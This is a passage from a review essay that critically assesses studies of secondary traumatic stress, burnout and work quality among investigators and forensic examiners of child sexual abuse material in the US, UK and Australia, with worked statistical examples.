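People with both roles also had lower job satisfaction than investigators, and reported more feelings of worthlessness and poorer concentration than examiners. Seigfried-Spellar suggests that it is harder to keep the material separate in one's mind after meeting the people involved. However, she used a significance threshold of 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. She compared three pairs of groups on 18 measures of well-being, which makes 54 comparisons. Chance alone would make about five of these significant, and she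 found seven. Agencies that combine the roles may also do so because they cannot afford to separate them, and thin staffing could cause distress by itself.

In a 2024 paper, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues analysed the 470 participants in the New Hampshire data who were investigators, examiners or both. Examiners who also investigated had higher burnout scores than those who did not, although they saw fewer images and videos.

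The team mainly compared the 248 people who only investigated with the 222 who had any examining role. Examiners saw more images and videos, felt less control over their work and reported more avoidance. The difference in avoidance was small. A randomly chosen examiner would score higher than a randomly chosen investigator about 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Burnout was practically identical in the two groups.

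Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues then mapped each group's answers as a network, in which each link shows how closely two measures are related after accounting for the others. Of the 406 possible links between the 29 measures, 16 differed between investigators and examiners at the 5 per cent level. That many differences could easily arise by chance, and none remained significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. The team's suggestion that avoidance is tied to specific content among examiners, but to general exposure among investigators, is therefore only a hypothesis.

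This paper uses secondary traumatic stress and compassion fatigue as its theoretical framework but doesn't measure either with a dedicated scale. It uses short questionnaires on post-traumatic symptoms, depression and anxiety, and 12 questions about negative feelings at work as its burnout measure. It also treats secondary traumatic stress as another name for vicarious trauma, which the survey did not measure.

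### Symptoms that affect sex and family life

Some investigators find that the material intrudes on their sex lives. In *Sexual posttraumatic stress among investigators of child sexual abuse material*, Gewirtz-Meydan, Mitchell and O'Brien (2023) adapted four questions from a scale for survivors of sexual abuse. The questions covered how often, during sex, participants felt distant from their partner, remembered material from work, had negative feelings connected with it, or avoided something that reminded them of it.

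The percentages beside the four questions in this paper (70, 55, 48 and 50) are the shares of participants who answered each one, not the shares who had the symptom. Only 185 people answered all four. Their average total was 6.6 on a scale from 4 to 20, so most said they seldom had these experiences.

These symptoms were again unrelated to how much material people had viewed or how long they had done the work, but people who more often saw the kinds of content on the researchers' list had somewhat higher scores (r = .19). Women also scored higher than men. The paper's table gives this correlation as .23, but its text gives .52. Both links remained after the team adjusted for family circumstances and live-streamed material.

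Participants with more depression, anxiety or post-traumatic symptoms were more likely to answer at least one of the questions, so the results may overstate how common the problem is. Embarrassment could also have kept some affected people from answering, which would make the results understate it. Similar studies have examined relationships with partners (*Correlates of intimate relationship satisfaction among investigators of child sexual abuse material*) and how 212 task force workers behave as parents (*Secondary Trauma and Parenting Practices in Internet Crimes against Children Task Force*, 2020).

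### Questions about the work itself

Researchers have asked task force staff far more about their lives than about the quality of their work. Brady measured secondary traumatic stress, burnout and compassion satisfaction. The New Hampshire team asked participants whether a shortage of examiners or the volume of cases was a problem in their agency, and how much things like a hobby or a strong family helped them stay "healthy and productive". The team did not ask how productive people were, how often they made mistakes or whether a colleague had ever corrected their grading.

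In their 2024 paper, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues write that stress and exhaustion can reduce "effectiveness in investigations", but they had no data to test this. The final report classes 102 participants (20 per cent) as having high burnout, apparently relative to the sample's average. The burnout score measures feelings such as hopelessness and anger about work, not work output.

Seigfried-Spellar's questions about concentration come closest to measuring ability to work. In her final analysis, investigators (p = .03) and people who worked as both investigators and examiners (p = .02) had worse concentration scores than examiners. If the difference is real, it matters because the job involves sorting thousands of files. Its size is hard to judge, though, because the paper's table of average well-being scores repeats figures from its table of coping methods. Participants also rated their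 own concentration. The New Hampshire team's short questionnaires had no questions about concentration.

To keep its survey anonymous, the New Hampshire team switched off all tracking and advised people to use a private browser window. This probably encouraged frank answers about mental health, but it also made it impossible to match a person's symptoms with their case records, which would have given better evidence. Researchers could have assigned code numbers and had a third party link the two sets of data, though some officers would surely have declined for fear of being judged unfit for duty.

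Participants in the New Hampshire survey reported habits that could directly affect their judgments. Fifty-three per cent often turned the sound down or off, 59 per cent often tried not to focus on any image or video for too long, and 12 per cent often reduced the size of images. These habits may protect viewers, but could also make them miss a detail that would help to grade an image or identify a child. Mitchell and colleagues examined only how the habits related to mood, symptoms and well-being.

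## British police units and forensic analysts

The New Hampshire team did not recruit a comparison group. British research partly fills this gap because some surveys cover detectives who mainly interview children, adult survivors and suspects, while others cover staff who mainly view files. The two jobs overlap, however. *How we can protect the protectors* describes British personnel whose tasks can include working directly with victims and offenders, reading grooming chats and grading images. *Secondary investigator research*, from the police wellbeing service Oscar Kilo, summarises a 2020 survey of 3,469 detectives, 62 per cent of whom had viewed large volumes of abuse imagery at least once.

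### Detectives who mostly meet victims and suspects

For *Secondary traumatic stress in police officers investigating childhood sexual abuse*, Hurrell, Draycott and Andrews (2018) surveyed 101 officers in child abuse investigation units online. They approached all 43 police forces in England and Wales, and 12 agreed to take part. According to Oscar Kilo, the number of child protection officers in those forces ranged from 12 to 75. Together the forces therefore had at least 207 officers, so fewer than half of those eligible completed the questionnaire.

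Thirty-five of the 101 officers had symptoms above the survey's threshold for traumatic stress (95 per cent confidence interval about 26 to 44 per cent). The University of Essex's *Police officers at risk of PTSD when investigating child sexual abuse cases* (2018), a press release from a co-author's employer, describes these officers as suffering from secondary traumatic stress. Oscar Kilo's summary describes them as meeting the criterion for PTSD, which a single questionnaire cannot establish. Twelve officers had moderate to severe anxiety, and six had moderate depression.

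Officers who had conducted more interviews with victims, survivors and suspects in the past six months had more symptoms. In the press release, one of the researchers calls this finding "extremely important" for police forces, but Oscar Kilo describes the correlation as small. Officers who do more interviews probably also have more cases, more paperwork and longer hours, so the interviews themselves may not be the cause. Time in the unit, age, gender, length of police service and a history of childhood abuse made no detectable difference to symptoms.

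Hurrell and colleagues also found that officers with more symptoms used more coping strategies, both positive and negative. Brady, by contrast, found fewer symptoms among American task force staff who often used positive strategies. The British result makes most sense if distress comes first and people who feel worse try more ways of coping. A correlation between coping and symptoms therefore does not prove that the coping works.

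MacEachern, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Secondary Traumatic Stress*, surveyed detectives in the family protection units of one British force. The detectives took statements from victims and interviewed suspects, and they also handled sexual assaults, cot deaths and missing persons. The force sent out 100 questionnaires and 63 people replied. The researchers used the STSS, which they reworded for police after discussion with Bride.

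The mean score was 29.8, near the bottom of the usual mild band. The paper's abstract states that over half of the detectives had symptoms, but its table shows 32 of the 63 (51 per cent) in the lowest band, "little or no" secondary traumatic stress, and 31 (49 per cent) with at least mild symptoms.

The bands are a bigger problem than this slip. MacEachern and colleagues label them by percentile, with boundaries at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th. The last column of the table below gives the share of any group that would fall in each band if researchers cut the group at its own percentiles.

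| STSS score | Label | Detectives | Share | Share expected from the percentiles alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | Little or none | 32 | 51% | 50% |
| 29–34 | Mild | 14 | 22% | 25% |
| 35–42 | Moderate | 10 | 16% | 15% |
| 43–49 | High | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 and over | Severe | 4 | 6% | 5% |

The match is so close that the boundaries may well come from the detectives' own scores. If so, about half of them would have had "some symptoms" however healthy or ill they were. The boundaries could instead come from social workers, who averaged 29.5 in an early study by Bride, in which case the detectives were about as distressed as social workers. Either way, "over half" is a poor guide to how many detectives were unwell. A person can reach the mild band by answering "never" to five of the 17 questions and choosing the next lowest answer for the other 12.

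Bride's cut-off of 38 is more informative. Between 11 and 27 per cent of the detectives reached it, since all seven in the top two bands scored above it and the ten in the moderate band could be on either side. At the American federal laboratory, where staff viewed files all day, 36 per cent reached it. The laboratory's mean was also about six points higher, but chance could produce a gap of that size in samples of 28 and 63 people.

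Men and women had similar scores overall. All four people in the severe band were women, which would happen about one time in 13 if gender made no difference.

Oscar Kilo summarises a London survey of 142 officers in which those who worked with adult rape victims had more secondary traumatic stress and burnout than those who worked with children. This suggests that cases with children are not always the hardest.

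### Internet investigators and forensic staff

The British figures do not show clearly higher scores among internet investigators than among detectives, so they do not support the idea that viewing files is much more harmful than meeting victims. MacEachern and colleagues cite a comparison in which 10.4 per cent of 288 British investigators of online child exploitation had severe STSS scores, against 15.3 per cent of Americans. Among the 63 detectives, the rate was 6 per cent, but that is only four people, and the true rate could easily be as high as 10 per cent.

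*Extraversion, neuroticism and secondary trauma in Internet child abuse investigators* (Tehrani, 2016) covers 126 investigators from two British forces, who took a personality test and completed questionnaires on anxiety, depression, burnout and trauma. Secondary traumatic stress was lower than in earlier studies. It was more common among women, introverts and people who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions strongly. The link with neuroticism is partly due to overlap between the measures, because people who are currently anxious and low also tend to describe themselves as worriers on a personality test.

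According to Oscar Kilo, Tehrani attributed the low rate to the teams being made up of volunteers with understanding managers, and to the forces screening recruits and running support sessions. If she is right, these investigators may have been healthier than those in a typical unit from the start. The study had no group without screening or support, so it cannot separate the effect of selecting resilient people from the effect of supporting them.

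*Protecting the Protectors*, a larger and more recent study, covers 661 British CSAM investigators. According to a summary in *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators* (Cullen and Duran, 2026), exposure to disturbing media, avoidance and self-blame were risk factors for depression and anxiety, while workplace support, distraction and feeling valued were protective. The New Hampshire survey had similar results for support and respect, but not for exposure.

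No study has followed a British group long enough to see whether symptoms build up with years in the job. Cullen and Duran found 62 studies of analysts, examiners and similar staff, 18 of them British. Only two of the 62 were longitudinal, and both were American. Results from studies done at a single point in time are mixed. The London officers had more symptoms the longer they had worked in their current role, whereas Hurrell and colleagues found no relationship with time in the unit. Among the seven analysts interviewed by Strickland and colleagues, those with less than five years in the job seemed to enjoy it more, and all those who had been there longer described symptoms.

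### Workability

The British study that comes closest to addressing job performance is Tehrani's *Psychological well-being and workability in child abuse investigators* (2018). It covers 2,294 officers and staff in seven forces that had introduced psychological screening for people in child protection work. About 82 per cent of those who received the questionnaire returned it, a much higher rate than Hurrell's team achieved.

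Workability is a person's own estimate of how well they can meet the demands of their job. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to score their current ability against their lifetime best, for example seven out of ten. Tehrani found that people with lower workability had more symptoms of anxiety, depression, primary trauma (a reaction to events in a person's own life) and secondary trauma. Oscar Kilo lists workability and adverse childhood experiences as the strongest predictors of mental health in the study, although childhood experiences were not related to secondary trauma.

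These links were highly significant (p < 0.001), but in a sample of 2,294 even a correlation of .07 would be, so the p-value doesn't show that they were strong. Workability, time in the role and childhood experiences together accounted for 12 to 23 per cent of the variation in each symptom measure. Workability alone cannot account for more than all three together, so its correlation with any of these measures was at most about .48 (the square root of 0.23), which would be moderate, and was probably lower.

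Tehrani used workability to predict symptoms, but the same correlation could appear if symptoms made people worse at the job, which is the effect that matters for work quality. Distress may also have changed only the rating, as with the laboratory staff's efficacy scores. Suppose that Marta, the invented examiner, is exhausted and rates herself five out of ten, yet grades images as accurately as ever. Her colleague feels fine, rates himself nine and regularly misjudges the ages of older adolescents. A manager relying on these ratings would correctly give Marta a lighter caseload but would check her grades instead of her colleague's.

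Another weakness of self-ratings in a screening programme is that people have a reason to appear well. Half of the 40 analysts and secondary investigators interviewed by Duran and Woodhams mentioned six-monthly assessments of their fitness for the work, and participants said it was easy to give the desired answers and stay in the job. One of Strickland and colleagues' analysts said that staff were "frightened" to disclose difficulties because managers might remove them from their post. Tehrani's data did not include names, but people who distrust screening may still answer cautiously. Low symptom rates and high workability in screened units could therefore be partly a product of the screening.

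### Treating the material as evidence

Interviews give a better idea of what people do when they open a disturbing file. Many British investigators describe switching to an analytical stance, focusing on the question they must answer about the material and trying not to take in what is happening to the child. In a study that Oscar Kilo summarises, Parkes, Graham-Kevan and Bryce interviewed 11 English officers who worked with sexual offence material. One officer called this switch putting on a "police head". Analysts in Strickland and colleagues' study spoke of viewing the material as "just evidence".

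Duran and Woodhams give the most detail, although their interviewees worked on many kinds of violent crime and were not all British. Twenty-two of the 40 said they processed distressing material only shallowly, concentrating on the coding or solving the crime. Eleven treated a case as a puzzle, and ten talked about wearing an "analytical or investigator hat". Some told themselves the material was fiction. Five experienced people said a warning from a colleague about what a case contained helped them prepare.

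A clear purpose seems to make the switch easier. One analyst, whom Strickland and colleagues call Danny, said that wanting to identify a child and the person responsible let him look past the images. He described feeling euphoria when a jury convicted one suspect. His colleagues complained that they seldom heard how their cases ended, so they miss out on the same reward.

The stance fails in fairly predictable circumstances:

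- **Video.** All seven analysts described the toll of grading live abuse cases, and found it almost impossible to treat a video as mere evidence.
- **Words.** One analyst found some chat logs and written stories more real than images. Some of Duran and Woodhams' interviewees came close to breaking down over vividly detailed victim reports.
- **Resemblance to home.** Parents were more affected by cases with children, and some people with pets by cruelty to animals.
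- **Knowing the child.** A detective in MacEachern and colleagues' survey lost sleep over a recording of the abuse of a child whom she had already interviewed.

The last case fits Seigfried-Spellar's suggestion that people who both investigate cases and examine the material find it harder to keep the material separate in their minds. For them, one recording of a child they have met may be more distressing than thousands of images of strangers.

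Emotional detachment may become less useful over the years. Cullen and Duran summarise interviews with seven British forensic science investigators in which detachment appears as a protective factor but its long-term use as a risk factor. They also cover interviews by Denk-Florea and colleagues with 22 people in English law enforcement who worked with distressing material. Participants reported flashbacks and sleep problems. The review also lists desensitisation as a risk factor, although many investigators see it as a sign that they are coping. Strickland and colleagues doubt that detachment works in the long term because, on one theory of PTSD, keeping a memory at a distance also prevents a person from processing it.

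An analyst called Jess said she had become desensitised. Caring about the work used to come naturally, but she now had to make a conscious effort to do so. An examiner who no longer cares could still apply a legal category correctly, but might be less inclined to spend another hour working out where an unidentified child lives.

### Concentration, thoroughness and avoided cases

The analytical stance should improve judgments if "shallow" means that investigators set their emotions aside but look just as carefully, because grading depends on what an image shows. If they also look less carefully, they will miss things. Duran and Woodhams' interviewees described how they protected themselves, and nobody compared their conclusions with those of a colleague who worked differently. British tests of how consistently people grade images are a separate line of research.

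Twenty-two of the 40 interviewees took the victim's perspective at least some of the time because it helped them understand the case, and 14 of these also kept their own perspective as analysts. Since 22 of the 40 also described processing the material shallowly, at least four did both. A crime analyst who has to explain an offender's behaviour may need to imagine the scene, whereas someone sorting images into Categories A to C usually does not. Analysts who need to imagine the scene therefore have less opportunity to protect themselves by processing the material shallowly, as their colleagues do.

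To protect themselves, twelve interviewees deliberately avoided material that resembled their own lives, such as child cases after they had children, and eight watched recordings with the sound off. Managers often let people decline a case, but not every unit could allow this. Declining a case need not lower the quality of the work, and may raise it if the examiner would otherwise have hurried, but it means more exposure for whoever takes the case instead. Leaving the sound off is riskier because nobody else may ever listen to the recording.

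Strickland and colleagues' analysts took breaks in a more orderly way, by asking for a fraud case after several abuse cases in a row. This keeps a trained person working while they recover. Giving up on a problem altogether appears to be a worse sign. *Coping with the toll of child sexual abuse investigations* (Easton, Synnott and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 68 police personnel, found severe problems among a minority, particularly those who coped by venting, blaming themselves or disengaging. Distress may cause disengagement as easily as result from it, but either way a supervisor who notices someone giving up has a reason to check on them and their recent work.

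Interviewees who talked about thoroughness usually blamed targets for limiting it. Twenty-eight of Duran and Woodhams' 40 participants found deadlines a challenge, and many felt that managers cared more about the quantity of work than its quality. Danny described a "sausage factory mentality" of getting jobs out of the door, and a colleague said there was no time to polish anything. These accounts suggest that a backlog could lower work quality even in a unit where nobody had trauma symptoms. Workload also makes it harder to measure the effect of symptoms, since the most overloaded units may have both the most distressed staff and the least time for each case.

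MacEachern and colleagues provide the most direct reports of trouble with concentration. Difficulty concentrating was their detectives' second most common arousal symptom, after hypervigilance, and difficulty remembering information about the people in their cases was among the more common avoidance symptoms. One detective wrote that being tired and stressed led to "slowness of mind and easy confusion" in incidents that required attention to detail. Distress could plausibly lead to mistakes in this way, but this is one person's account, and she was describing tiredness and stress in general. Over half of the detectives said the work had made them more empathetic, and one supervisor considered empathy useful in investigations.

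In the 2020 survey of detectives, 66 per cent reported working while psychologically unwell. Their colleagues may not notice, because much of the police treats composure as a sign of competence. Seven British officers kept diaries for another study, which Oscar Kilo summarises. They believed that their force unofficially judged performance by emotional control, and they deliberately distanced themselves from their feelings. Supervisors' ratings in such a force would partly measure how well people hide distress, so an investigator who conceals symptoms and makes more mistakes could be rated above one who asks for help and grades material accurately.

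## Australian investigators, and why reported rates differ

Most of the American and British researchers looked for symptoms and found them in a sizeable minority of investigators. An Australian team asked more broadly how satisfied investigators were with their lives, and got more positive results.

### Life satisfaction among Australian police

Tomyn, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the Subjective Well-Being of Australian Internet Child Exploitation Investigators*, gave the Personal Wellbeing Index to 139 officers who investigate online child exploitation. This questionnaire measures satisfaction with separate parts of life, such as health, relationships and achievements, and combines the answers into one score. The team compared these officers with 102 police who did other work and with 55,697 adults from the first 28 rounds of a national survey.

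The investigators' average was close to that of the other police and above the range in which the average for Australian adults normally falls. Tomyn and colleagues conclude that the investigators are resilient.

The comparison with the public would flatter almost any police unit. The national sample includes people who are unemployed or too ill to work, whereas police officers have a steady salary and had to be fit enough to get the job. The 102 other officers are a much fairer comparison, but there were few of them. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two police groups is:

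√(1/139 + 1/102) ≈ 0.13

The 95 per cent interval therefore extends about a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the observed gap. If the job had lowered the wellbeing of a fifth of the investigators by a whole standard deviation each, which would be a serious fall, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.2 standard deviations. A survey of this size could easily miss that. The Australian result is good evidence that the typical investigator is doing fine, but weak evidence about whether a minority is doing badly.

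Being satisfied also doesn't rule out having symptoms. Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar (2025), in *A behavioral health needs assessment and general psychological well-being*, surveyed 94 certified forensic examiners in the United States. Seventy-one per cent were somewhat or extremely satisfied with their job, but 17 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. Job satisfaction averaged 3.4 out of 5 among those above the cut-off and 3.9 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Job satisfaction is narrower than life satisfaction, but these results make it plausible that some of the 139 Australians were content with their lives and also slept badly.

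Satisfaction with relationships and achievements predicted the investigators' overall life satisfaction more strongly than in the national sample. Tomyn and colleagues take their results as a sign of how much support from the organisation, friends and family helps. That may be right, but an officer with a happy marriage will tend to rate life highly whether or not the marriage protects against the effects of the material.

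### Interviews with 32 investigators

Several of the same researchers also conducted individual, anonymous telephone interviews with 32 Australian investigators from nine jurisdictions. In Powell, Cassematis and colleagues (2014), *Police officers’ perceptions of the challenges involved in Internet Child Exploitation investigation*, the investigators did not describe viewing the material as a major source of stress or as particularly traumatic. They complained about relationships at work, workload and resources, and the rooms they worked in. According to Lundmark and colleagues, 30 of the 32 said that the work had not substantially harmed their wellbeing and that they would recommend it to others.

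Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a low number. If the job had seriously affected a fifth of all Australian investigators, a random sample of 32 would include two or fewer such people only about 3% of the time. This calculation is only a guide, because Powell and colleagues sought a varied sample rather than a random one.

The word "substantial" may explain more. An investigator can have unwelcome thoughts, or become stricter with their children, and still sincerely say that the work has done no substantial harm. The Australian investigators did report some effects, and Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar cite the team's later paper, Powell, Cassematis and colleagues (2015), *Police officers' perceptions of their reactions to viewing internet child exploitation material*, for a reduced desire for physical closeness with partners. Every Australian police organisation was also a partner in the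 research. This probably helped the team reach people across the country, but some officers may have wondered, despite the anonymity, what their employer would learn.

Powell and colleagues write that the problems investigators named in the interviews restrict their capacity to investigate, and that a lighter workload, closer collaboration and better rooms would help them do the job. As in Britain, investigators blamed their working conditions more than the images, but nobody checked their accounts against their case records.

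### Setting the studies side by side

Lundmark and colleagues reviewed 33 papers, including the Australian studies. Most investigators had few symptoms of traumatic stress, burnout, depression or anxiety, but roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the sample, had high or severe levels. Comparisons with other occupations conflict. Scores were high at the federal laboratory and ordinary among the Australians, while another paper found lower average anxiety and depression than in other occupations.

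The 33 papers cover about 23 separate groups of people, because 14 of the papers come from four sets of data. The 32 Australian interviewees account for three papers, six British investigators for two, and the New Hampshire team's survey for several more. This repetition doesn't distort any single rate, but counting papers overstates how many groups agree. Nearly all the groups are from English-speaking countries.

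The figure of 20 to 30 per cent is therefore a rough summary, because the scoping review mapped the research without combining the results into a single estimate. The figure is compatible with the Australian survey, which could have missed problems in a fifth of its participants, but it is harder to reconcile with the interviews.

### Where researchers set the cut-off

Some of the variation comes from the questionnaires. At the federal laboratory, the same answers gave a rate of 36 per cent or 18 per cent, depending on the cut-off.

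One can compare cut-offs across scales by calculating how far each lies between the lowest and highest possible scores. On the STSS, which runs from 17 to 85, a cut-off of 38 is (38 − 17) / (85 − 17), or 31 per cent of the way up.

| Group | Scale and cut-off | Position on the scale | Share above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 US task force staff (Seigfried-Spellar) | Older PTSD checklist (17 to 85), 30 | 19% | 22–42%, depending on role |
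| 28 US laboratory staff (Perez and colleagues) | STSS (17 to 85), 38 | 31% | 36% |
| The same 28 | STSS, 49 | 47% | 18% |
| 94 US examiners (Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar) | PTSD checklist for DSM-5 (0 to 80), 31 | 39% | 17% |

The questions differ, so the third column is only a rough guide. Even so, the lowest cut-off goes with the highest rate in the table, and the two strictest go with the lowest rates. If Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar had set their cut-off 19 per cent of the way up the scale, it would have been about 15 points, close to their group's average score, and many more than 17 per cent would have scored above it. They wrote that the 16 people above their cut-off "met the diagnostic criteria for PTSD", which is a stronger claim than a questionnaire can support.

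Their survey also casts doubt on the earlier finding that combining the roles of investigator and examiner is harder on people. Among those with both roles, 17 per cent (seven of 41) were above the cut-off, the same share as among those who were only examiners (nine of 53).

Researchers can get even higher figures by asking people whether the work has affected them at all. In *Dealing with the personal impact of crimes against children*, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that 49 per cent of British investigators who view abuse images felt a negative impact. One investigator designed the questionnaire. The figure is far higher than the two in 32 Australians who did not rule out substantial harm, but the two questions are so different that both results could be accurate.

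### Who gets the job, and who answers the survey

Differences in recruitment could also produce real differences in health, as may have happened in the screened British teams that Tehrani surveyed. The Australian comparison with other police controls for selection into the police but not into the child exploitation unit, and officers who choose this work may well be those who expect to cope with it.

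Self-selection can bias a survey's results in either direction, but it cannot explain the high rate at the federal laboratory, where 85 per cent of staff took part. Like the surveys of the American task forces, the survey of 94 examiners is more exposed to this bias. Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar recruited through mailing lists, offered a ten-dollar gift card and encouraged people to forward the invitation. They removed 13 responses that looked like bot or repeat entries.

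Fear of being judged unfit should lower reported rates, since it matters most to people who have symptoms to hide. In the same survey, examiners above the PTSD cut-off agreed more strongly than the rest that getting help might affect their promotion (2.9 against 2.1 on a five-point scale) and that others would see them as weak (3.2 against 2.3). The survey was anonymous, so they had less to fear from answering than staff in a screening programme do. Across the whole sample, Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar found that practical obstacles, such as getting an appointment or time off, were greater barriers to seeking help than this fear.

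### The people who have left

The healthy worker effect is harder to deal with because surveys of current staff miss the people who have left. Suppose 100 people start work in a unit, 30 develop serious symptoms, and 15 of those 30 leave while everyone else stays. Researchers who then survey the unit will find symptoms in 15 of the remaining 85 people, or 18 per cent, although the job harmed 30 per cent of those who started. If the unit replaces the leavers with 15 healthy recruits, the figure falls to 15 per cent.

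More generally, let P be the share of starters who develop symptoms, a the share of those people who leave, and b the share of everyone else who leaves. The rate in a survey of the remaining staff is:

observed rate = P(1 − a) / [P(1 − a) + (1 − P)(1 − b)]

The bias depends on the difference between a and b, not on how many people leave. If half of both groups leave, the measured rate is still the correct 30 per cent. The survey can also overestimate the rate. Private firms recruit experienced forensic examiners and may prefer those who are coping well. If 10 per cent of the people with symptoms leave and 40 per cent of the others do, 27 of the remaining 69 have symptoms, or 39 per cent.

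The 30 per cent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to take the job or what an employer owes its former staff. The 18 per cent figure comes from a survey of current staff, so it directly measures how many of the people now grading images are unwell. The healthy worker effect is therefore a smaller problem for studying work quality than for studying health, although it hides any poor judgments that people made before they left.

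Some evidence suggests that affected investigators leave more often. Those with more secondary traumatic stress are more inclined to leave, and in CREST's *Exploring Trauma in Child Exploitation Investigators*, a guide from a British security research centre, five of six investigators thought that the stress of the role called for a time limit. But none of the surveys in Lundmark and colleagues' review counted who actually left, so nobody can yet put real values of a and b into the formula.

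### Habituation, and a survey that followed the same people

Another explanation for low rates is habituation. According to Lundmark and colleagues, results from some of the studies indicate that stress falls over time for most investigators because they get used to the material. In a survey of current staff, habituation is hard to distinguish from the departure of those who did not adapt.

Following the same people over time avoids much of this difficulty. Lundmark and colleagues found no longitudinal studies that met their criteria, but Craun and colleagues had published one on investigators at an American federal agency, *A Longitudinal Examination of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Law Enforcement* (2014). They call the participants deputies, so the agency was probably the US Marshals Service, whose deputies track down fugitives, including sex offenders. Some may have seen far less CSAM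 than a forensic examiner does.

The investigators' secondary traumatic stress scores were fairly stable over three years, which is evidence against both a steady build-up of symptoms and a gradual recovery in most people. The survey provides little evidence about the first months in the job, when habituation might be quickest, because it was not limited to new recruits.

Investigators who more often coped by denial had higher scores a year later, and those with more supportive supervisors had lower scores. Measuring coping first is an improvement on a one-off survey, but it does not establish whether denial raised the later scores. Because scores were stable, people who were already unwell in the first year could have been in denial then and still been unwell in the second. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing people who started with the same score.

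People who stopped answering the study's surveys after the second round had reported less difficulty with disturbing media than the others had. If investigators who are untroubled by the material lose interest in surveys about it, voluntary surveys will overstate how common symptoms are, which is the opposite of the healthy worker effect. Both could be happening in the same agency, because dropping out of a survey is not the same as leaving the job.

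Years of service were almost unrelated to PTSD scores among Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar's examiners (r = .06, 95 per cent interval about −.15 to .26). Habituation and accumulation may both be weak, or they may cancel each other out.

Research on prison officers is less reassuring. Schwartz et al. (2024), in *The accumulated impact of critical incident exposure on correctional officers' mental health*, followed officers in three Minnesota prisons and found that symptoms of PTSD, depression and anxiety worsened as officers experienced more critical incidents. Allen and Schwartz (2025), in *Correctional Officers With More Service Time*, followed 343 officers in the same state and found that persistent problems were more likely among those with longer service. The comparison is loose, because prison officers face physical danger at work and examiners watching recordings do not, but it does show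 that long service doesn't necessarily make people less affected.

### Amount and kind of exposure

Lundmark and colleagues cite four papers in which the amount or frequency of exposure plays a major role in wellbeing, and two in which neither the amount or frequency of exposure nor its duration is systematically related to wellbeing. In the federal laboratory, symptoms correlated with time spent working with disturbing material, but the much larger New Hampshire survey found almost no relationship between exposure and symptoms.

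The healthy worker effect could produce this disagreement by itself. For example, 40 of 100 people who view a lot of material might develop symptoms, compared with 20 of 100 who view little. If 25 of the 40 move to other work and none of the 20 do, a survey will find symptoms in 15 of the remaining 75 heavy viewers and 20 of the 100 light viewers. Both rates are 20 per cent, so the survey would miss the doubled risk. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in the New Hampshire sample.

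The findings are more consistent about which material is worst. Investigators find video with sound more distressing than pictures, and they describe violence, infant victims and parents abusing their own children as especially upsetting. Most of this evidence is investigators' own accounts of what upsets them. In the New Hampshire survey, people who often saw material with sound did not have significantly more symptoms than others.

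The two findings are compatible if distress at the time and lasting symptoms are separate. Craun and colleagues explain in a note that a deputy may find material very hard to view and still have no signs of secondary traumatic stress. Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar cite an earlier study in which at least 90 per cent of forensic analysts found evidence of child abuse stressful, while 28 per cent of digital forensic examiners met its criteria for secondary traumatic stress.

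Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar's own survey casts some doubt on the idea that video is more distressing than still images. Examiners whose main duties included images reported more distress than other examiners on 11 of 16 types of symptom, and eight of these differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Video examiners reported more distress on only five, with three of the differences significant. They suggest that a still image leaves the viewer to imagine the rest, and that image examiners see more material and have to grade it. But the groups overlap heavily, since 28 of the 94 people had image, video and audio work among their main duties. The survey also did not record what people had viewed. Only 22 of the 64 examiners in specialised units were in a unit for child sexual exploitation, so some of the distress will have come from other crimes.

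### Symptoms and the ability to concentrate

Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar's survey offers a clue about work quality. Examiners above the PTSD cut-off averaged 3.3 on a five-point measure of trouble concentrating, compared with 1.9 for the others. The gap is more than one and a half standard deviations, which is large for this research. Part of it arises because the PTSD checklist includes concentration problems, so people who have them are more likely to score above the cut-off.

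Examiners above the cut-off were also much more likely to think that counselling would improve their productivity. The sample as a whole split almost evenly between yes, no and indifferent on this question. Their answer implies that they thought their productivity had room to improve, but like any self-rating, it is weak evidence that it did.

Lundmark and colleagues suggest that shutting off emotions may instead raise productivity in the short term but harm wellbeing later. If so, an investigator's output could hold steady or even rise while their health got worse, and a manager who watched only the number of completed cases would see no reason to step in.

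## How consistently analysts judge the material

A manager cannot tell from the number of completed cases whether the grades in them were right. A few researchers have tested the grading by comparing different people's answers. Two British studies had five participants each, and a Dutch police experiment had two reviewers.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of images to which two people give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose Marta, the invented examiner, and a colleague each decide which of the same 1,000 images are illegal.

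| | Colleague: illegal | Colleague: legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta: illegal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Marta: legal | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The analysts agreed on 900 of 1,000 images, a raw agreement of 90 per cent, but most of those 900 were plainly legal. Of the 150 images that at least one analyst called illegal, they agreed on only 50.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce. Marta and her colleague each call 10 per cent of the images illegal. If they had handed out their labels at random at that rate, both would have said "illegal" for 1 per cent of images and "legal" for 81 per cent, which makes 82 per cent agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieved:

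κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but these bands are a convention. Kappa also depends on the proportion of images in each category. If half of the 1,000 images were illegal, the same 90 per cent raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, because the agreement expected by chance would be only 50 per cent.

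### Deciding whether an image is illegal

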